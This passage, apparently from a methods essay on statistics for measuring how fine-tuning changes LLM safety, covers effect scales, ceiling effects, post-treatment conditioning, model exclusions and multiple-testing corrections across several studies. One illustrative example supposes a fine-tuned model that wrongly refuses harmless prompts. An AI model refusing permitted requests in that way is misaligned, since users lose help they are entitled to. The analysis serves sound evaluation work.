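| Hindi | English | 30.2% | 76.8% | +46.6 points | 2.5 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | +25.4 points | 2.5 |
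| Portuguese | English | 30.2% | 72.0% | +41.8 points | 2.4 |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | +42.6 points | 3.4 |

After training in Hindi, compliance rose 21 points more in English than in Hindi, but it grew by the same factor in both. After training in Portuguese, the increases were almost equal in points but not in ratio.

Such disagreements are unavoidable. If a fine-tune adds $d$ points to a starting rate $p_0$ and thereby multiplies it by $r$, then $d = p_0(r-1)$. So if two slices start at different rates and the fine-tune has any effect, they cannot share both $d$ and $r$, and the attribute that separates them must modify the effect on at least one scale, the difference or the ratio.

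Hawkins and colleagues use ratios to report that training in another language usually amplifies the change in safety. They also note that compliance usually starts lower in languages other than English, and a lower starting rate makes the same percentage-point increase look larger as a ratio. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish the rates before and after training. Percentage points are the natural choice for measuring how many more users get a bad response.

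Rates near 0% or 100% cause a related problem because they can move far in only one direction. In the study by Taraghi and colleagues, three of the four base models gave safe responses to every child-abuse prompt, and the fourth did so 93% of the time, so safety in that category had almost no room to improve. Malware, the only category that improved significantly, started at an average of 67.5%. Limited room to improve can't explain the whole pattern, however, since fraud started at 68.3% and had one of the steepest falls.

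### Attributes that the fine-tune itself changes

Suppose a fine-tuned model wrongly refuses 10% of harmless prompts, chosen at random, and apologises each time. The original model answered them all. No property of the prompts modifies the effect. But if the evaluator groups responses by whether they contain an apology, the effect on the answer rate is −100 percentage points in the group with apologies and zero in the other. With 200 prompts, the p-value is tiny. The apology is part of the harm, so the evaluator can't use it to predict which users will be harmed.

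The same mistake can be harder to spot when an evaluator drops cases based on how a model responded. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated different parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and compared how often models refused. In a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly restated about 70% of the prompts. Keeping only those prompts changed one difference in refusal rates from 5.3 points to 4.6 and another from 5.3 to 6.0. Zhou and colleagues treat these results as secondary because translation affects understanding, so the restriction "conditions on a post-treatment variable".

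Both main studies defined their slices correctly, by the language of the prompt or the hazard category that the benchmark gave it. But Taraghi and colleagues excluded 29 of their 264 fine-tuned models because training had damaged them. Ten produced invalid outputs, and 19 had become much worse at conversation. The exclusions left at most three of the 18 Llama models trained with a method called prompt tuning, so the finding that Llama's safety is stable is weak evidence about that method. Taraghi and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may hide the worst damage, although they doubt that anyone would deploy such models.

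An evaluator can avoid these problems by labelling prompts before either model responds and keeping every prompt in the analysis. The original model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a prompt, can also define a slice, since the fine-tune can't change it. The label must come from a different response than the one in the comparison, though. Otherwise, chance variation in that one response would affect both the label and the measured effect.

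### Which corrections the studies made

Hawkins and colleagues tested 12 correlations between the amount of text online in a language and the change in compliance, without correcting for the number of tests. Two had p-values below 0.05 (0.005 and 0.035), and chance alone would produce 0.6 such results on average. Neither passes BH with a 5% target, and only the smaller one passes with a 10% target. They did not test whether the effect differed between English prompts and prompts in the training language, the comparison needed to identify prompt language as a modifier.

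Taraghi and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction when comparing pairs of training methods or base models, but not across the 11 hazard categories. About 250 of their tests by category had no correction at all, enough to produce about 13 false positives if nothing had changed. They concede that the number of tests may have inflated the error rate. Each test also covers only one category, so the five significant results don't establish that the effect of fine-tuning differs between hazard categories.

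Zhou and colleagues were more careful. They fixed six main comparisons in advance, kept all versions of a request together when calculating uncertainty, and checked their judges against human grades for 185 responses. Three of their four main differences in refusal had uncorrected p-values between 0.013 and 0.021. Holm's procedure, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni, raised all three to 0.065, so none was significant after correction.
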